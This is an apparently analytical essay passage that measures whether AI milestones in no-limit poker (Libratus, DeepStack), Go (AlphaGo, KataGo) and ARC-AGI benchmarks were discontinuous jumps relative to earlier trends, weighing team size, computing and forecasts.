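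Carnegie Mellon's Tartanian7 won both rankings in 2014. It beat all 13 opponents, but its three closest matches had margins of only 20 to 33 mbb. There was no competition in 2015. In 2016 Carnegie Mellon's Baby Tartanian8 won both rankings after the organisers corrected an error in which some extra matches had reused the same sequence of cards (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2016).

### Solving a smaller game

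No-limit hold'em is far too large to solve directly, so the leading programs solved a smaller version. Their developers grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes, such as half the pot, the whole pot or all of a player's chips. Each program computed a strategy for the smaller game in advance and used it in the real one.

The goal was a Nash equilibrium, which in this two-player game is a strategy that no opponent can beat in the long run. The usual way to approximate one is counterfactual regret minimisation, in which the program plays a huge number of hands against itself. At each decision, it compares what each action would have won with the average for its current strategy. The difference is the action's regret, and the program keeps a running total for each action. The next time it faces that decision, it chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional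 to those totals.

Suppose the program starts by folding, calling and raising equally often. In one situation, folding would lose 4 chips, calling would win 1 and raising would win 3. The average is zero, so the regrets are −4, 1 and 3. Next time the program calls a quarter of the time and raises three-quarters of the time. Its opponent in self-play adjusts too, so a raise that wins at first may lose later. The average of all these changing strategies approaches an equilibrium of the small game.

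A problem arises when a real opponent bets an amount that the small game leaves out, because the program has to treat the bet as one of the sizes that game includes. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) describes how Claudico, a Carnegie Mellon program that Ganzfried helped write, did this. If an opponent bet 100 chips into a pot of 500, and the nearest sizes in the small game were zero and a quarter of the pot, Claudico treated the bet as zero one time in six and as a quarter of the pot otherwise.

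These errors build up over a hand. Claudico once folded after putting in almost 10,000 of its 20,000 chips because it was following a strategy for a situation where it had put in about 7,000. The same weakness had appeared in the first no-limit competition in 2007, where PokeMinn finished ninth of ten but won heavily against second-placed Tartanian, apparently because Tartanian treated PokeMinn's big opening bets as much smaller ones.

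### Close rivals with large flaws

For years, researchers had no practical way to measure how far a no-limit bot was from an equilibrium, so they ranked bots by playing them against each other. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a test that needs little computation. Its test program can look up how a bot would play every possible hand. It uses the bot's bets to calculate how likely each hidden hand is, then picks the action that would win most if nobody bet again. Since the test program plays legal poker, its average winnings are a lower bound on what a perfect opponent could win.

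Lisý and Bowling tested the 2013 and 2014 versions of Hyperborean and the second- and third-placed bots of 2016, Slumbot and Act1. Each bot lost more than 3,180 mbb, over four times what a player loses by always folding. Even when the test program could only fold or call, it won between 407 and 1,048 mbb. They could not test Baby Tartanian8 before their deadline, but they expected it to be highly exploitable too.

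The top three programs of 2016 finished within 24 mbb of each other, but they shared very large flaws that kept them far from the best possible play. Much of the loss came from grouping hands together. A program that distinguished every hand avoided this problem but could consider only two bet sizes, and it lost 2,403 mbb when the test program used other sizes.

Always folding would not have been a better way to play against real opponents, though, because they don't have the test program's complete access to each bot's strategy. Professionals won only about 92 mbb from Claudico. But the test showed that the best programs were much further from an equilibrium than their results against each other suggested.

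Atari had a weak baseline partly because few people had worked on the older methods. That explanation fits poker less well, since several groups had spent years refining the same approach and seem to have reached its limits. Lisý and Bowling thought a "substantial paradigm shift" was necessary. They were well placed to say so, because both were also working on DeepStack, which finished its games against professionals that same month.

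### Re-solving the position during play

DeepStack came from researchers in Alberta and Prague, and Libratus from Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon. The main idea they share is to calculate a new strategy for the position a hand has actually reached.

Solving a later part of the game separately is harder in poker than in chess, because the best play depends on which cards each player might hold, and that depends on how they would have played those cards earlier. Ganzfried illustrates the problem with rock-paper-scissors. If the first player chooses all three options equally often, every reply does equally well. A program that solves only the second player's turn could settle on always playing rock, and the first player could then switch to paper and win every time.

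DeepStack and Libratus guard against this by estimating how much the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand. When either program re-solves a position, it gives the opponent an imaginary choice between taking that amount and playing on. The new strategy has to do well against an opponent with this choice, so it can't improve against some hands by becoming easy to beat with others.

DeepStack re-solves at every decision. It looks a few actions ahead, and beyond that a neural network trained on millions of random poker situations estimates what each hand is worth. Libratus mostly follows a precomputed "blueprint" strategy for the first two betting rounds. After that it re-solves, using the opponent's exact bet instead of rounding it. During its match against professionals, it spent the nights working out replies to bet sizes they had used often.

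In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm used a small version of poker in which they could calculate exactly how much a strategy would lose to a worst-case opponent. Re-solving reduced the loss from 1,465 to 119 mbb. DeepStack did well on Lisý and Bowling's test, where the test program lost at least 350 mbb in every setting.

Claudico had already recalculated its play in the last betting round, though without the safeguard, and one of its human opponents considered this the strongest part of its game. Methods with the safeguard had existed for about three years, but Brown and Sandholm report that nobody used them in practice because they did worse in matches between programs.

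### Three contests with professionals

| Program | Dates | Opponents | Hands | Program's result (mbb) | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico | April–May 2015 | four heads-up specialists | 80,000 | −92 | at the 90% level, not 95% |
| DeepStack | November–December 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | +492, or +486 adjusted for luck | over 4 standard deviations, or over 20 adjusted |
| Libratus | January 2017 | four heads-up specialists | 120,000 | +147 | P = 0.0002 |

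Claudico's match was the first between a program and top professionals at no-limit hold'em. To reduce luck, each player had a partner who played the same hands against Claudico with the cards reversed. Even so, 80,000 hands were barely enough to show that the humans were better. Ganzfried calls the result "relatively decisive" for the humans, while *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) puts it on the very edge of statistical significance.

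DeepStack's developers adjusted for luck by estimating how much of each result came from the cards and from DeepStack's own random choices, then subtracting that part. The adjustment can change who appears to have played better. Martin Sturc, the highest-ranked professional, won 515 mbb from DeepStack in chips, but after the adjustment DeepStack was ahead by an estimated 70 mbb.

DeepStack's margin was more than three times Libratus's, but it faced easier opponents. Brown and Sandholm point out that these opponents did not specialise in heads-up no-limit, and that DeepStack was never shown to beat the best earlier programs. Only 11 of the 33 professionals finished their 3,000 hands, and only the top three of those won prizes. Against those 11, DeepStack's adjusted margin was 394 mbb, and it beat ten of them by statistically significant margins. This is good evidence that DeepStack could beat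 professionals, but not that it was stronger than Libratus.

Libratus faced a harder test. Two of its four opponents, Jason Les and Dong Kim, had been on the team that beat Claudico. Libratus finished ahead of each of the four. The significance figure was calculated as if the hands were independent, although both sides changed their play during the match. This is unlikely to matter much with such a large lead over 120,000 hands.

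### Computing hours and the new method

After the 2015 defeat, Sandholm and his students scrapped Claudico and started again, Communications of the ACM reports. Their new program, Libratus, won 20 months later. In TOP500's *Bridges supercomputer used to build AI model for beating humans at poker*, Sandholm says building Libratus took around 15 million core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour), compared with 2 to 3 million for Claudico. That is five to seven and a half times as much computation.

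The compute figure for Claudico is uncertain. Brown and Sandholm (2015), in *Claudico*, say only that it took more than one million core-hours. Ganzfried describes running 961 cores for several months. Three months would be about two million core-hours, so Sandholm's later figure seems reasonable.

The extra computing alone does not seem to have been enough. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) reports that Baby Tartanian8 used about 2 million core-hours. Libratus lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 8 ± 15 mbb when it used only its blueprint, and won by 63 ± 28 mbb when it also used re-solving.

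The amount of computing DeepStack used also suggests that the method mattered more than computing power. Generating most of its training data took over 175 core-years, or about 1.5 million core-hours, which is probably less than Claudico used. The rest took half a year of graphics processor time. So one of the two winning teams beat professionals without a large increase in computing.

### The counting rule on three poker records

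AI Impacts' rule can't measure the jump in matches against humans because it requires two earlier results, and Claudico's is the only one. Polaris, an Alberta program, lost to professionals in 2007 and beat them in 2008, but those matches were limit hold'em.

How far Libratus was ahead of the trend depends on how earlier no-limit programs would have done against these professionals, and there is no data on that. If the best program of 2007 would have lost 750 mbb to them, the same as folding every hand, then progress up to Claudico averaged about 84 mbb a year. Libratus did 239 mbb better than Claudico, which would put it only about one year ahead of the trend. If the 2007 program would have lost 250 mbb, the earlier rate was about 20 mbb a year and Libratus was ten years ahead, right at the threshold for a substantial discontinuity. Poker programs have no ratings on a human scale like those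 used to measure the trend in Go programs.

Neither program entered the competition, partly because of its rules, so the official competition record shows no jump from either. Sandholm said that Baby Tartanian8 was scaled down to fit a 200-gigabyte limit, and that the limit on processing ruled out sophisticated calculation during play. These rules kept the contest affordable but discouraged such calculation, which was the method that beat the professionals.

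Tests outside the competition give a partial measure of progress. In 2014 Tartanian7 beat the two strongest programs of 2013 by 39 and 103 mbb, which gives two possible rates for a year's progress. Lisý and Bowling also measured how much a program loses to a strong opponent that knows its full strategy. The largest loss they found for the 2013 version of Hyperborean was 5,062 mbb, compared with 3,302 mbb for Act1 in 2016.

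| Record | Earlier trend | New result | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches against professionals | one result, −92 | Libratus, +147 | no rate |
| Matches between programs | gain of 39 to 103 mbb a year | Libratus, 63 ahead of Baby Tartanian8 after about a year | −0.4 to +0.6 years |
| Loss in Lisý and Bowling's test | about 680 mbb less each year | DeepStack, no loss found | about 4 years |

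None of these jumps reaches ten years, and none would count as robust. The trend for matches between programs comes from a single year, and winning margins aren't strictly additive. Act1 did better than Slumbot on Lisý and Bowling's test but lost to it in the competition. The four-year figure is probably too high, since DeepStack may have flaws that the test could not find. Still, for Libratus to be ten years ahead in matches between programs, the earlier rate of progress would have to be less than 6 mbb a year, far below either estimate.

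The next competition also suggests that programs were improving quickly. Slumbot had lost to the 2016 winner by only 12 mbb. In the 2017 results for the elimination ranking, it lost by an average of 107 mbb to the five programs above it (Waugh, 2017, *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*). Unless Slumbot had become weaker, other competitors had improved by an amount similar to Libratus's lead over Baby Tartanian8.

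The match record looks more abrupt than the others mainly because it is so short. Nobody had organised a no-limit match against top professionals before 2015, so the record doesn't show the years of improvement before then. The opponents also matter, because programs built in the same way tended to use similar bet sizes, while professionals could look for sizes that caused rounding errors. A program that stopped rounding therefore probably gained more against people than against other programs.

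### Cheaper programs after 2017

The computation needed for strong play fell quickly. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* introduced Modicum in 2018. Its precomputed strategy took 700 core-hours, about one twenty-thousandth of what Libratus used, and it played on an ordinary four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Modicum beat Baby Tartanian8 by 6 ± 5 mbb and Slumbot by 11 ± 9 mbb. It was therefore slightly better than recent competition winners, but probably much weaker than Libratus.

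Modicum is also a cleaner test of re-solving than Libratus, because it used so little advance computation. Without re-solving, it lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 57 mbb. Re-solving with limited lookahead therefore made up for Baby Tartanian8 having used almost 3,000 times as much advance computation.

In 2019 Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. It trained in eight days and played on one node of a supercomputer, according to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn't Chess*. Libratus had needed two months to develop its strategies and 50 nodes to play. Brown said of the multi-player game, "I don't think anybody thought it would be that cheap." The 15 million core-hours behind Libratus were therefore a poor guide to what later programs would need, though Pluribus does not add to the two-player record.

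In 2025 and 2026, general-purpose language models were also playing no-limit hold'em against each other. Those games rank the models relative to one another but provide little evidence of how they would do against Libratus or a professional.

### The staff and computing behind earlier poker programs

Serious attempts came before the programs that beat the professionals, judged by staff and computing power. Alberta's team for the 2006 limit competition had 11 members, and the DeepStack paper has ten authors. Three people created Claudico, and the Libratus paper has two authors.

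Libratus used much more computing than earlier no-limit programs, but less than ten times what poker researchers had used before. In 2015 the Alberta group's program Cepheus essentially solved limit hold'em, a simpler version of the game. That took over 900 processor-years, or about 8 million processor-hours, roughly half the Libratus total.

The phrase is a somewhat better fit for the 1990s programs that Rubin and Watson applied it to, although those were small academic projects. Claudico's match was the first serious attempt to beat top professionals at heads-up no-limit, and Claudico lost. Libratus, the same group's second attempt, had several times the computing power and used it better.

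## Go: a large team meets a 35-year trend set by small ones

Computer Go had a much longer record than computer poker, and people and programs were ranked on the same scale. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates the first Go program to 1968, when Albert Zobrist wrote it as part of a thesis on pattern recognition. Until DeepMind built AlphaGo, nearly everyone who improved on it worked alone, in a pair or in a university group.

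In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A weaker player can start with extra stones as a handicap, and each amateur rank is worth about one handicap stone. Weaker amateurs have kyu ranks, which count down to 1 as they improve, and stronger amateurs have dan ranks, which count up. Professionals have their own dan scale, with much smaller steps.

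### One stone a year

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. The older evidence includes the Ing Cup, a computer Go contest that ran until 2000. Its winner played strong human players in their early teens, with bigger prizes for winning at smaller handicaps. Programs gained slightly less than a stone a year there, but unevenly. The handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not fall at all during a separate three-year period.

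The later evidence is better because programs began playing people regularly on an online server called KGS. A version of the program Zen gained close to one dan a year there between 2009 and 2013. For the years before KGS, Grace relied partly on estimates by David Fotland, who wrote a leading Go program. Fotland warned that the data for those years were poor because programs seldom played in human tournaments.

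Small teams whose computers kept improving set the trend of one stone a year. Faster computers account for around half of that trend. In the tests that Grace cites, doubling a program's computation added roughly 100 Elo points, and less as the program got stronger. The other half came from very few people. Individuals or pairs wrote nine of the 14 programs Grace names, and university groups wrote the other five.

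### The best programs of 2015 and AlphaGo

Crazy Stone and Zen, two of the strongest programs before AlphaGo, played at a high amateur level. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by playing many partly random games from the resulting position and counting the wins. According to *Performance Trends in AI* (2017), Crazy Stone and other leading programs did this without deep learning or graphics processors.

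*AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) describes a burst of activity in computer Go in the weeks and months before DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo in January 2016. One or two researchers at Facebook had combined a neural network with tree search in a program called darkforest. Its best version held a solid 5-dan rank on KGS, two or three ranks higher than a few months earlier. In January an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan, reportedly because its developers had also added neural networks.

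AlphaGo used a policy network to give each move a probability of being worth trying, and a value network to estimate who was winning, so the program didn't have to play every line to the end. DeepMind trained AlphaGo partly on a large collection of human games from KGS and partly by self-play.

Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who has rebuilt AlphaGo, explained the search in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. At each step the program follows the move with the highest total of two terms, its average result so far and a bonus for moves it has neglected:

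average result + c × policy probability × √(all visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this move).

Here c is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. Suppose c is 1 and the program has made 100 visits from the current position. It has tried one move 80 times with an average result of 0.55, and the policy network gives that move a probability of 0.3. The move's bonus is about 0.04, for a total of 0.59. Another move has an average of 0.50 after only four visits and a probability of 0.2. Its bonus is 0.40 and its total is 0.90, so the program tries that move next. If every legal move had the same probability, the search would waste much of its time on hundreds of bad moves.

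DeepMind's team had 15 to 20 people. Brundage knew of no earlier Go team nearly as large and compared the effort to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaGo's largest version ran on 280 graphics processors and 1,920 ordinary ones. Brundage found no other Go program with more than about 36 ordinary processors, although the largest version of darkforest used 64 graphics processors.

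In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, three times the European champion, 5–0 in formal games. Fan won two of the five informal games, which allowed less thinking time. The following March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Fortune's *Korean player beats AlphaGo* (2016) reports that Lee admitted he had underestimated the program, and that DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, said Lee's one win would help the team find its weaknesses. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0.

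### Eleven years ahead, or ten

The best-known attempt to measure AlphaGo's lead over the trend comes from a written discussion in September 2021 between Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky, three researchers concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo as a sudden jump. Christiano, who expects jumps mainly where few people have been working, thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of the jump.

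Christiano first measured progress in stones, extending Grace's rate of one stone a year to cover 1980 to 2015. However, her data stop in 2013, and by Brundage's account the top rank on KGS rose more slowly after 2011. The best programs of 2012 were about 4 or 5 dan. By DeepMind's own ratings, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger, and Christiano attributed one of those stones to its extra computing power during play. That put AlphaGo roughly on the trend.

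But AlphaGo kept improving, so Christiano thought a later version was a fairer test. After Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in stones, Christiano repeated the calculation in Elo points. He estimated that earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year and that AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the 2012 system. That gain equals 16 years of earlier progress but took five years, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of the earlier trend. The program he meant was AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, which learned without human games. Its ratings come from DeepMind's 2017 paper.

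Christiano then reduced his estimate from 11 years to between seven and nine. Faster hardware during play explained at least two of the 11 years. Ratings based on self-play also tend to exaggerate gaps between very strong programs, because a new version may beat its predecessor by exploiting flaws that other opponents would never find. In a later note, he gave ten years as his overall best guess, without explaining why he had raised the estimate.

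Ten years is exactly the threshold for a substantial discontinuity, so small changes in the inputs can change whether the jump qualifies. On DeepMind's rating scale, one stone equals 230 Elo points. If programs had been gaining a full stone a year, the earlier rate was 230 points a year rather than 200, and the unadjusted jump shrinks from 11 years to 8.9. It falls below ten years if the earlier rate was above about 213 points a year, and nobody knows that rate precisely enough to rule this out.

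The result also depends on treating five years of work as one step. The table below uses Christiano's figures to compare two DeepMind programs, each with the record before it.

| Step | Gain (Elo) | Years of earlier progress | Years elapsed | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 programs to AlphaGo, October 2015 | 920 to 1,150 | 4.6 to 5.8 | 3 | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 2,050 to 2,280 | 10.3 to 11.4 | 2 | 8.3 to 9.4 |
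| Both steps together | 3,200 | 16 | 5 | 11 |

Neither step was as much as ten years ahead of the trend, and the program that beat Fan Hui was less than three years ahead. Adding the version that beat Lee would split the second step into smaller ones. If the quick advances of the 2015 and 2016 versions count as the start of a new trend, AlphaGo Zero has to be compared with DeepMind's own recent pace, and most of its lead probably disappears.

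Still, the lead of about ten years in Go means more than the larger leads in Atari or StarCraft. Many programs by unrelated people had set the Go trend, so its slope is much less likely to be due to chance.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a unit. He asked what the history of computer chess would look like if researchers measured it in pawn handicaps, and whether the small steps between professional ranks were small in Elo terms too. Christiano replied that by "stone" he meant only a fixed Elo gap, the one that equals a handicap stone among amateurs, and that he did not fully trust DeepMind's conversion. Yudkowsky accepted the clarification.

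A match in July 2026 shows how far the two meanings of "stone" can diverge. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that he received a two-stone handicap and extra time to make the chances roughly equal. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. He lost the first game and won the second. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reports that he also won the third, by 11 and a half points.

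By Christiano's figures, AlphaGo Zero was about eight Elo stones stronger than AlphaGo, which was within one or two stones of the best humans. That would put AlphaGo Zero six or seven stones above them. If KataGo is about as strong as AlphaGo Zero, and an Elo stone equalled a real handicap stone at that level, a two-stone handicap should not have been nearly enough for Shin.

In real handicap stones, the jump therefore looks much smaller. AlphaGo was four or five stones above the 2012 programs, the best humans were one or two above AlphaGo, and KataGo seems to be about two above the best humans. If AlphaGo Zero was as strong as KataGo, programs gained seven to nine stones in five years, which is only two to four years ahead of the trend. This rough figure is probably too low, because Shin's time advantage narrowed the gap and human players have learned a lot from programs since 2016. It still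 supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that stones make the history look smoother.

He also objected that Elo was the obvious measure, and that someone looking back could search for a different one that made AlphaGo seem predictable. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the argument more generally. Progress can look gradual once people know which quantity to plot, even if it didn't look gradual by the measures they cared about at the time.

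Christiano answered that his Go graph was older than AlphaGo, so nobody had made it with hindsight. That is a good defence of the trend, which Grace published in 2013, but not of Christiano's choice in 2021 of which two programs to compare. However, he chose the later and stronger DeepMind program, which raised the estimate and weakened his own case.

Yudkowsky also called going from 5-dan amateur to top professional in four years "a HELL of a leap", and doubted that the 2012 programs had really been 5 dan. He suspected they had earned the rank under narrow conditions, such as fast games. If so, the earlier trend was slower than one stone a year and the jump was larger. Grace, however, reports general agreement that KGS ratings measured strength well.

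Christiano's arithmetic also doesn't account for how much of AlphaGo was new. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Yudkowsky's view that AlphaGo contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI technology but still broke the trend in Go. It seems right that a system with many technical precursors can still cause a jump in playing strength, but this leaves open whether the small innovation or the large team broke the trend.

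### Adjusting for hardware, data and effort

Brundage had addressed this five years earlier, in an essay he posted about ten days before the Lee match. He argued that people should adjust a result for hardware, training data and effort before deciding how surprising it is.

His evidence was best for hardware. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on machines of different sizes, at two seconds a move. The weakest version, with one graphics processor and 48 ordinary ones, had an Elo rating of around 2,200, only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen. The strongest was rated well over 3,000. Extra hardware alone took the same program from amateur to professional level.

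Going from one graphics processor to 280 takes about eight doublings, so a gain of 800 points is about 100 per doubling, the same as Grace had found for much weaker programs. Subtracting those 800 points from AlphaGo's lead over the 2012 programs leaves between 120 and 350. At the old rate, programs would have gained 600 points in those three years, about half from hardware and roughly 300 from better software. On this crude comparison, the 2015 AlphaGo was close to the trend or behind it.

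The other two adjustments, for data and effort, are harder to quantify. DeepMind collected its human games from KGS, and Brundage had not checked what data earlier programs had used. He reasoned that a large group of leading experts ought to make progress on a problem, so their success is weaker evidence of a breakthrough. He would have been more impressed if DeepMind had applied DQN, its Atari program, to Go and got the same result. But the team included specialists in computer Go, such as David Silver and Aja Huang, and some of AlphaGo's search used hand-designed features.

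Brundage therefore proposed tracking several states of the art instead of one. Crazy Stone held a record for a small team with little computing power, and AlphaGo held one for a team of more than a dozen top researchers with huge computing power. OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* later made a related proposal to track the best results achieved with small amounts of computing power.

Separate records for large and small teams would make AlphaGo's jump impossible to measure, because it would be the first entry in the large-team series. This avoids attributing progress to an algorithm when it came from a larger budget. But it also means no first serious attempt could count as a discontinuity, however far ahead it was. Brundage's adjustments are more useful for explaining a jump than for deciding whether one happened, since anyone who cares about the effects of a strong program has to deal with the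 best one that exists, whatever its budget.

### Forecasts before AlphaGo

Extrapolating the small-team trend gave quite an accurate forecast. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita used it to predict that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016, one year later than Yamashita predicted.

Yamashita's forecast was probably lucky as well as sensible. Brundage notes that progress slowed after 2011, so Yamashita might well have forecast a later date if he had repeated the analysis in early 2015. DeepMind's large team then brought progress back to the earlier trend, and that part of its gain does not count towards a discontinuity.

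Experts disagreed more than later accounts suggest. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had expected the milestone to take about another decade. But Michael Bowling, who later worked on the poker program DeepStack, told Brundage in early 2015 that it would take five years at most. At a meeting around the same time, game AI specialists generally thought that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. They could not have known when such an effort would begin, and a trend set by small teams does not include that information.

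Short-term forecasting became easier once DeepMind had published its hardware tests. Brundage extended the relation between graphics processors and Elo to about five minutes of thinking per move and got a rating of around 3,500, roughly Lee's level, even without better algorithms. He concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning, and it did.

### What it cost to repeat the result

AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimates a computing cost of about $10 million for the first system that reached AlphaGo Zero's level, including experiments before the main training run.

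According to Jang, by 2020 David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street had cut the computation needed to train a very strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40 with his open-source project KataGo. In the interview with Patel, Jang said that work that once took a whole DeepMind team and millions of dollars now took a few thousand dollars of rented computing, with help from language models that write code.

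At 2017 prices, a fortyfold saving would bring $10 million down to $250,000. Reaching, say, $5,000 takes a further fiftyfold saving, which presumably comes from cheaper hardware, fewer failed experiments and perhaps a less ambitious target. Most of DeepMind's spending was therefore unnecessary for anyone who already knew what to build. A few programmers in 2015 might still not have been able to do the same for a similar sum, because they would have had to discover the method and didn't have KataGo, which Jang could use to see how strong a program can become.

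Progress by small teams sped up too. If KataGo had reached AlphaGo Zero's strength by 2020, it was 3,200 Elo points above the programs of 2012. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of eight, so KataGo would be eight years ahead of the trend set by individuals and small groups. The figure is approximate because Jang was not certain that KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo Zero. However, Wu could build on DeepMind's published methods, so even a separate record for small teams would reflect much of what the large team had learned.

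## ARC-AGI and unsolved mathematics problems: benchmarks that record prior effort

Brundage had to infer the effort behind earlier Go programs from team sizes and processor counts. The effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, is better documented because its organisers published the entrants, prize money and winning scores of their contests. For some unsolved mathematics problems, there are estimates of how many people had seriously tried to solve them.

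The AI researcher François Chollet released ARC-AGI in 2019 to test whether a program can work out a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, such as filling every closed shape with red. The program gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old ones should not help. Two people who tried the 100 puzzles in the private test set scored 97% and 98%.

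### Contest entrants from 2020 to 2025

Chollet ran the first contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The figures below come mainly from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and from ARC Prize's history of the contests.

| Year | Teams | Prize money offered | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 913 | $20,000 | 20% |
| 2022 | 118 | $100,000 | at most 33% |
| 2023 | over 265 | $100,000 | 30–33% |
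| 2024 | 1,430 | over $1 million | 55.5% |
| 2025 (harder puzzles) | 1,455 | $1 million | 24% |

Prize money alone is a poor measure of effort. The 2022 contest offered five times as much as the first one but drew about an eighth as many teams, perhaps because it did not run on Kaggle. Most of the money was also hard to win. The 2025 contest, for example, reserved $700,000 for a score of at least 85% on *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and nobody reached that score.

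The 2020 winner used brute-force search, trying combinations of simple hand-written grid operations until one reproduced all the examples. Refinements of this method led the field for the next three years, but the best score rose by only 13 points in that time. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, attribute the slow progress to the field's preference for ever larger models that could not adapt to new tasks.

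Their own figures suggest that the early scores also understated what the old method could do, as happened with linear learners on Atari. Together, the 2020 entries solved 49% of the private puzzles, and a single brute-force program later reached 40%.

In 2024 the prize grew tenfold and five times as many teams entered. The team MindsAI raised its score from 33% to 55.5% in five months using test-time training, which adjusts a neural network on each puzzle's own examples before it answers. MindsAI would not publish its code, so the first prize went to a team that scored 53.5%. By AI Impacts' rule, MindsAI's gain was about five years ahead of a linear trend from 2020 to 2023, or three years ahead of an exponential one. The trend has only two points, but neither figure is close to the ten-year threshold.

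These were mostly small efforts. A Kaggle entry in 2024 could use one graphics processor for 12 hours, or about $10 of computing. The larger laboratories were only starting to take an interest. ARC Prize (2024) knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had begun working on the puzzles that year, and had heard from several large companies with internal projects.

### What o3 added

General-purpose language models lagged far behind the contest programs. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model released in September 2024, scored 18%.

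Three months later an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called this "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". The lower score took six samples and about $26 per puzzle. The higher one took 1,024 samples and about $4,560 per puzzle, or $456,000 for the set of 100. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

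Whether o3 was a discontinuity depends on which earlier systems it is compared with. The table applies AI Impacts' rule to o3's 75.7% score, assuming linear progress.

| Earlier record | Last score before o3 | Earlier rate (points a year) | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best system of any kind, from 2020 | 53.6% | 3.6 to 7.5 | 3 to 6 years |
| General models, from GPT-3 in 2020 | 18% | about 4 | about 13 years |
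| General models, from GPT-4o in May 2024 | 18% | about 39 | about 1 year |

The rates in the first row come from the contest record up to 2023 and from the whole period up to late 2024. That row also mixes scores from two test sets that may differ in difficulty. Even so, the first two rows clearly differ, and the organisers' claim fits the history of language models much better than the history of the benchmark, on which small teams' programs had already passed 50%.

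The 13-year figure is also sensitive to the choice of trend. Its trend is based mostly on several years of scores near zero, but scores had begun to climb quickly before o3 appeared. After GPT-4o, they rose to 14% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then to 18% with o1-preview. If those two gains count as the start of a new trend, most of the jump disappears.

Language models could also do much more than their direct answers showed. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had reached 43% by having GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and keeping those that reproduced the examples. ARC Prize's best guess was that o3 carries out a similar search in its own reasoning. If so, part of the jump in scores came from building into the model a kind of search that contest entrants already used.

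OpenAI had trained this o3 on 300 of the 400 public training puzzles (75%), and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the different version that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting, about the same as the 2024 contest winner.

### Later versions under constant attention

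ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format but has harder puzzles. That year Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI scores for their models, so laboratories were interested in this version almost from the start.

ARC-AGI-3, released a year later, consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. For each level a program completes, it scores

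(actions a human needed ÷ actions the program needed)²,

with a cap for programs that are much more efficient than people. A program that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline therefore gets 25% for the level.

The next table shows selected records for general models. Most of the ARC-AGI-2 scores up to March 2026 come from a list kept by There's An AI For That, and those from July 2026 onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

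| Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, at most 3% | |
| July 2025 | Grok 4, 15.9% | |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 37.6% | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 54.2% | |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 83.3% | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, 92.5% | Claude Opus 5, 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6, 95.0% | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% or 99.9% |
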